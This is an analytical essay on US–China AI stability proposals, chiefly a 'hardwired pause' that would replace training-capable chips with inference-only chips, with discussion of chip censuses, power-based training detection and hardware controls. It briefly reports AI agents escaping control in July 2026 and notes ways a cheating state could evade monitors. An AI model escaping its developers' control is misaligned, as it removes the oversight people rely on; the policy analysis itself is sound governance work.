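In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society harder to damage with AI. Mazarr calls this "Resilient Equilibrium" and argues that it comes closer than MAIM to what kept the nuclear peace. In the Cold War, neither side could gain by striking first because the other could always strike back, whereas MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first.

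The proposal rests on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small and uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. Mazarr expected the first serious dangers to be separate incidents, such as hostile groups using AI or systems escaping control. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits that expectation. The forecast is less likely to hold if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, as the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" expect. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends resilience whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it.

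Resilience can also make monitoring harder. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that a first strike could not destroy it. This would make it harder for a rival to gather the intelligence that the proposal also relies on, and almost impossible to verify a limit on training. Stronger cybersecurity and spare capacity at known sites would protect a country without this drawback.

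Patell and Guest examine an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. The promise is meant to make an attack on the United States less likely, and it can do so without being fully believable. Suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than a one in three chance of its own destruction. It thinks there is an 80% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 70% chance that the United States would get that advantage first, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy its rivals. Multiplied together, these put the rival's chance of destruction at about 45%, so it attacks. If the promise lowers the last figure to 50%, the chance falls to 28% and the rival does not attack. But if the rival is certain about the first two, the same promise lowers the chance only to 50%, and the rival still attacks.

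The United States could strengthen such a promise by writing it into the instructions that govern how American AI systems behave. Delaney suggests that a system could refuse to help overthrow a foreign government, and could block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. A rival would still have to check that the systems in military use followed those instructions, which could be at least as hard as checking how much computation went into training them. A rival that expects the United States to lose control of its AI would still want the training to stop, because the promise covers only American intentions.

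## The "hardwired pause": preventing training instead of detecting it

MIRI's draft and Plan A would both leave millions of chips that can train new models in working order and rely on inspectors to detect misuse. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposes to stop making such chips instead. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the idea in a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, and, with the economist Barry Eichengreen, in a Mint op-ed, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

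Under a "hardwired pause", chip factories would switch from making training-capable chips to making inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. States would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. Holliday thinks this could stop frontier training for about ten years. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause, provided each can be confident that the other is pausing too.

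### What an inference-only chip leaves out

During inference, when a model answers a question, its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed. The chip multiplies the input by the weights, layer by layer, to produce an output. Training begins the same way, but the chip then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes the weights accordingly. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of AI chips, notes that this takes extra kinds of operation, more memory and more precise arithmetic. A designer can leave these out of a chip meant only for inference.

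The Toronto start-up Taalas has gone furthest. Its HC1 chip has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, etched into the silicon. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, it produces about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. Nobody can train a new model on it, because the weights cannot change. It has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour, so an owner could still load modifications made elsewhere.

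A chip like this becomes obsolete as soon as a better model comes out, which has limited its appeal. Fithian and his co-authors point out in Mint that a pause on new models would remove that drawback. Size may be a harder problem. The HC1 holds eight billion weights on 815 square millimetres of silicon, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 HC1s. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) adds that fixing the weights in hardware removes only part of the work of inference, since the chip still has to move intermediate results.

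Other designs are more flexible but are weaker barriers. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip that fixes a model's architecture, the sequence of calculations, but loads the weights from memory so that the owner can update the model. The chip would run a secretly trained model of the same architecture as readily as an approved one. A general-purpose chip could instead be locked to run only code approved by an international authority, but a government with the chip in its own laboratory could try to break the lock.

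Some current inference chips could probably be adapted for training, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that future ones would have to be particularly inefficient at it. It estimates that suitable chips are one to four years away. How inefficient they must be depends on how many there are. If an inference-only chip could train at 1% of the speed of a training chip, ten million of them would match 100,000 training chips, roughly the number OpenAI used for its GPT-6 Astra model. Anyone cheating would have to divert all ten million from their declared work, which would be hard to hide, but a 100-fold slowdown is clearly not a safe margin on its own.

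### Watching factories instead of training runs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that the concentration of the chip industry makes computing power easier to detect, count and withhold. The hardwired pause depends on that concentration more than the other proposals do. Shipping one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML gets the mirrors for these machines from a single German firm, Zeiss. *AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* compares tracing $400 million machines with tracing $40,000 chips. A state that wanted to build its own machines would first have to develop the optics and lasers, each with its own suppliers and specialists.

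High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are better stages of production to monitor than advanced logic. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Monitors could not shut the logic factories without also stopping the supply of processors for other uses. If a government diverted 1% of the logic output that those four firms did not use, it would have about 7% as many processors as they did, but it would still need memory and packaging. The HC1 needs neither, so if most permitted chips were like it, any large order for high-bandwidth memory would require an explanation.

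Monitors would also have much more time. Suppose that a state would need five years to rebuild the missing parts of the industry in secret, and that other states have a 5% chance of noticing each month. They would have a 95% chance of noticing before the first chips appeared, but at the same monthly rate they would have only a 23% chance of catching a five-month training run. The long wait also helps an honest state, because a rival that was initially 30% sure that the state was building a secret factory would be only about 2% sure after five years without evidence of one.

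The negotiators of the ABM Treaty used similar reasoning when they restricted large radars. A ban on chip production also constrains a government that deterrence would not stop because it thinks the inspectors are incompetent or does not care about sanctions. That government still cannot train on chips it does not have. Deterrence is still needed to keep states from secretly building a chip factory, but other states have years to respond if one tries.

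The main complication is that China already has a separate chip industry. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* (2025), former American official Chris McGuire said that Huawei's best AI chip came close to an H100 on paper, though probably not in practice. He also said that Chinese factories seemed stuck with an older manufacturing process. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that SMIC, China's leading chip maker, planned to double its output from that process in 2026 without the newest ASML machines. By November, Alibaba was training its next Qwen models on chips it had designed itself, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

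Fithian told Nautilus that China still needs foreign components and has not come close to making everything itself. This dependence would help slow China if it refused to sign. If it did sign, cutting off ASML's sales would not be enough, because the existing machines would keep working. Inspectors would have to enter Chinese chip factories and check what they were producing. There would be few sites to inspect, but Beijing regards the industry as vital to its security, and Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security would apply to a chip factory as much as to a missile plant.

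### How long the pause could last

The op-ed's estimate is "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. Fithian first argues that a violation would have to be large. Training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. To train a model well beyond it, a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, while pretending that the chips were doing something else.

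This is a good argument on the first day of a pause, but hidden chips then wear out, which helps the monitors, and the computation needed for a given capability falls, which helps the cheat. The table shows how long 10,000 hidden chips would need for a training run equivalent to ten times Astra's, assuming that Astra's run used 100,000 chips for five months and that half of the hidden chips fail every two years.

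| Years after production stops | Hidden chips still working | Time needed if the computation required halves each year | Time needed if it falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 42 years | 42 years |
| 2 | 5,000 | 21 years | 9 years |
| 4 | 2,500 | 10 years | 2 years |
| 6 | 1,250 | 5 years | 5 to 6 months |
| 10 | 310 | 16 months | 8 days |

The longest training times are impossible in practice because the chips would fail first. If the compute required halves each year, which is at the slow end of the estimates for recent years, the pause lasts about a decade. If it falls to a third each year, the pause lasts about five years. If it falls to a tenth each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, then after only two years the run would take ten months. Wear on the chips can offset efficiency gains of up to about 41% a year.

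The number of hidden chips matters just as much. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's chips, which would be 20,000 to 280,000 chips today. A project with 280,000 chips as fast as OpenAI's could finish the run in about 18 months without any gain in efficiency. The op-ed accepts that a pause might not last without a thorough enough census of existing chips.

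Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have few large runs to test ideas on. But inference-only chips would still run models that can do research. Holliday is right that a model could not train its successor on such chips, but it could still look for better training algorithms, which a covert project could then use on its old chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that monitors would have to make sure capable models were not doing this work, but could check only the chips they knew about. Still, the hardwired pause removes the main source of pressure in Gan's model, because the stock of training chips would shrink instead of doubling.

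### The old chips in the meantime

Until factories could supply enough inference-only chips, existing chips would have to serve everybody who uses AI. Monitors would need to find them and check that they were not being used for training. Fithian thinks finding them is manageable because businesses declare expensive equipment to claim tax deductions, so most chips have "paper trails a mile long". That is convincing for American companies, but less so for a government hiding chips from foreign inspectors or for smuggled chips whose papers name the wrong country. A census that found 99% of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips would still miss 200,000, although they would probably belong to many different owners.

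Checking the declared chips would involve the same tools as in MIRI's draft, some of which are improving. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in declared inference when the chips work in sync. The method looks for patterns in power use, which is easier than calculating from total energy how much hidden work is possible. The only trick that weakened the detector was varying the amount of real work in each step, but an operator that wanted to cheat would presumably use it.

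If inspectors still had doubts, the operator could switch the old chips off. Barnett notes that this would normally mean losing the economic benefits of inference, which makes restraint much more expensive. But once enough inference-only chips existed, a state could retire its old chips and keep its AI services. This may be the proposal's most useful feature for monitors, because a shutdown is the simplest thing to check.

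No version of the plan would stop every training run. The op-ed concedes that a small model trained on a single computer may be impossible to detect. Such a run could not advance the frontier by itself, but small runs can improve large models that already exist. The op-ed also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. These would keep some chips and expertise in legal use, and inspectors would have to watch them closely, since Iraq's bomb designers worked at a site that inspectors knew about.

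### Chips that report on their owners

Milder proposals would let factories continue to make training chips but build controls into them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that issue signed certificates of the amount and type of computation they have done. Under a licensing scheme, a chip would need regular permission to keep working, and the issuer could withhold it from a chip that had been diverted. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes a similar scheme in which permission would come through the mobile phone network. It argues that investigators have had to reconstruct smuggling from shipping and payment records, often years later, because the chips themselves reported nothing.

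Chips could also prove roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a signal and the chip returns a signed answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 km of the server. But if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, another device can answer in its place.

These controls would preserve far more legitimate AI work than a hardwired pause, and developers could keep training below a limit. But the chip can still train, so enforcing the limit depends entirely on the security of the control. The controls also give someone power over the chip after its sale, and buyers may not trust whoever holds that power.

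China made this complaint about Nvidia's H20 chip on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks. American lawmakers had been calling for tracking devices in exported chips, and the regulator said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It offered no public evidence that the H20 contained either. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or a "kill switch", but it could not easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors lacked a hidden function.

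The complaint may have been partly tactical, since Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips anyway, but the underlying worry was reasonable. Jordamøn describes an American bill of March 2026, the Chip Security Act, that would put tracking technology into exported chips. A tracker that one country imposes on another is a means of control as well as verification, and in a crisis the country that issues licences could switch off its rival's data centres. Chips with etched weights avoid this problem because nobody can change their physical limits remotely. China would still have to accept a list of approved models and, unless it made its own inference-only chips, depend on foreign suppliers.

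### Would controls drive chip-making underground?

Critics of export controls argue that they taught China to do without American chips, and there is a lot of evidence for this. Jordamøn reports that in January 2026 Chinese customs officers received orders to block Nvidia's H200 just after Washington cleared it for sale. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share fell from 34% to 21%. If a pause had the same effect, it could leave the world with more chip factories to monitor.

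However, China built this industry openly because it had never agreed not to. A secret factory would have to hide its suppliers, engineers and equipment deliveries. The controls have also hurt China, at least for now. New American rules on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad took effect in November, and Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports possible delays of months to more than a year, with Huawei perhaps filling part of the gap by 2027. China opposes these controls, whereas an agreement that let it produce inference-only chips would give it less reason to build a secret industry. However, a government that expected the agreement to collapse would still want its own factories ready.

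### Costs and objections

A hardwired pause would end production of Nvidia's main product. When several AI executives merely called for a slowdown in September 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 3% in a day, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%. In the Los Angeles Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis said that a pause in new development would cause no "material slowdown", since existing models could go on serving customers. That supports the claim that most of the economic benefits would survive. But the analyst was not discussing a ban on the chips, which would hurt chipmakers much more. Some chipmakers could switch to inference-only chips, though the designs are new and few factories have experience with them.

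A pause on new models would also protect the companies that own the approved ones. The op-ed admits that they could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

Davidson's worry about Plan A, that stockpiled chips would speed up any race that followed, applies to other pauses too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses for a year while its computing power keeps growing. A pause at the start avoids about seven times as much risk as it adds, but one that begins after about the thirteenth month adds more than it avoids, because the laboratory by then holds a more dangerous model while it waits. The result assumes that danger rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, catching up could cancel the benefit. The hardwired pause reduces this problem more than Plan A does, since a race could not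 resume at full speed until factories had made new training chips. However, better algorithms would still have accumulated, and any remaining old chips could run them at once.

Others doubt that any treaty can do the job. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that five recognised states had nuclear weapons when governments ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that four more have acquired them since. It credits American power more than the treaty for keeping the number so low. The op-ed cites the same history as a reason to try. Four new nuclear states in more than half a century is a fairly good record for slowing the spread of a weapon, but a bad one if a single successful cheat would be a disaster. The objection about American power applies less to a plan that would use the control the United States and its allies have over lithography machines, although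 that control has limits where China already makes its own chips.

Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political willingness. Trump dismissed the risks behind the September call for a slowdown and said the United States had to keep upgrading its AI to stay ahead of China. Fithian and Holliday expect that serious cyberattacks could change what governments consider reasonable. But if governments waited for such attacks, factories would keep making training chips, and the census would have to find all of them.
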